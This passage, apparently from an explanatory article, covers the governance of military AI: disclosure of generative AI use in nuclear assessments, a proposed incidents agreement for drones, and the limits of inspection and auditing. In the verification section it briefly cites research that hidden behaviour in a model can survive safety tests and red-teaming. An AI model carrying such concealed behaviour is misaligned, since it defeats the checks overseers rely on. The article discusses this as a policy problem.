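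Shanahan thinks formal international bans are unlikely soon. He proposes that American leaders require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure takes little effort and lets staff keep using useful software. It would help a president who has seven minutes to decide, but only if staff had traced the sources beforehand.

### An agreement on incidents

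Rival militaries could also agree on how their machines behave when they meet. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required their ships to keep clear of each other, signal their manoeuvres and refrain from simulated attacks. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. It might set safe distances for drones, or give each side a way to explain a malfunction before the other responds.

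Under such an agreement, each side could watch whether the other's drones keep their distance, without seeing any software. The added distance would also give people more time to work out what a drone is doing, when they now have very little. But the agreement would apply only to visible encounters, so it could not stop a false intelligence report inside a headquarters. A government that wanted to provoke its rival could also still send a drone too close deliberately and blame a fault.

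### Can anyone check?

Inspectors can count missile silos but cannot tell from the outside whether a person approves each launch. A Patriot crew could switch its battery to automatic mode as soon as inspectors left.

Even with access to the software, inspectors could not read off how it would respond to an unfamiliar event, because developers train machine-learning models instead of writing out their rules. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research suggesting that behaviour hidden in a model can survive standard safety measures, including tests by people who try to make it misbehave. Governments also have good reason to refuse access, because a rival that learned to predict the software could learn to deceive it.

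Compliance is easier to check within one country, where auditors can have security clearance. A rule about time is also easier to audit than one about "appropriate" judgment. Staffing records alone can expose some violations. Three reviewers handling 1,000 proposals a day could spend an average of at most 4.3 minutes on each, even working around the clock, so they could not have followed a rule requiring ten minutes per proposal. The Senate committee's draft would require the military to keep the data and logic behind each choice of target. Auditors would also need to know when each reviewer opened and approved each file.
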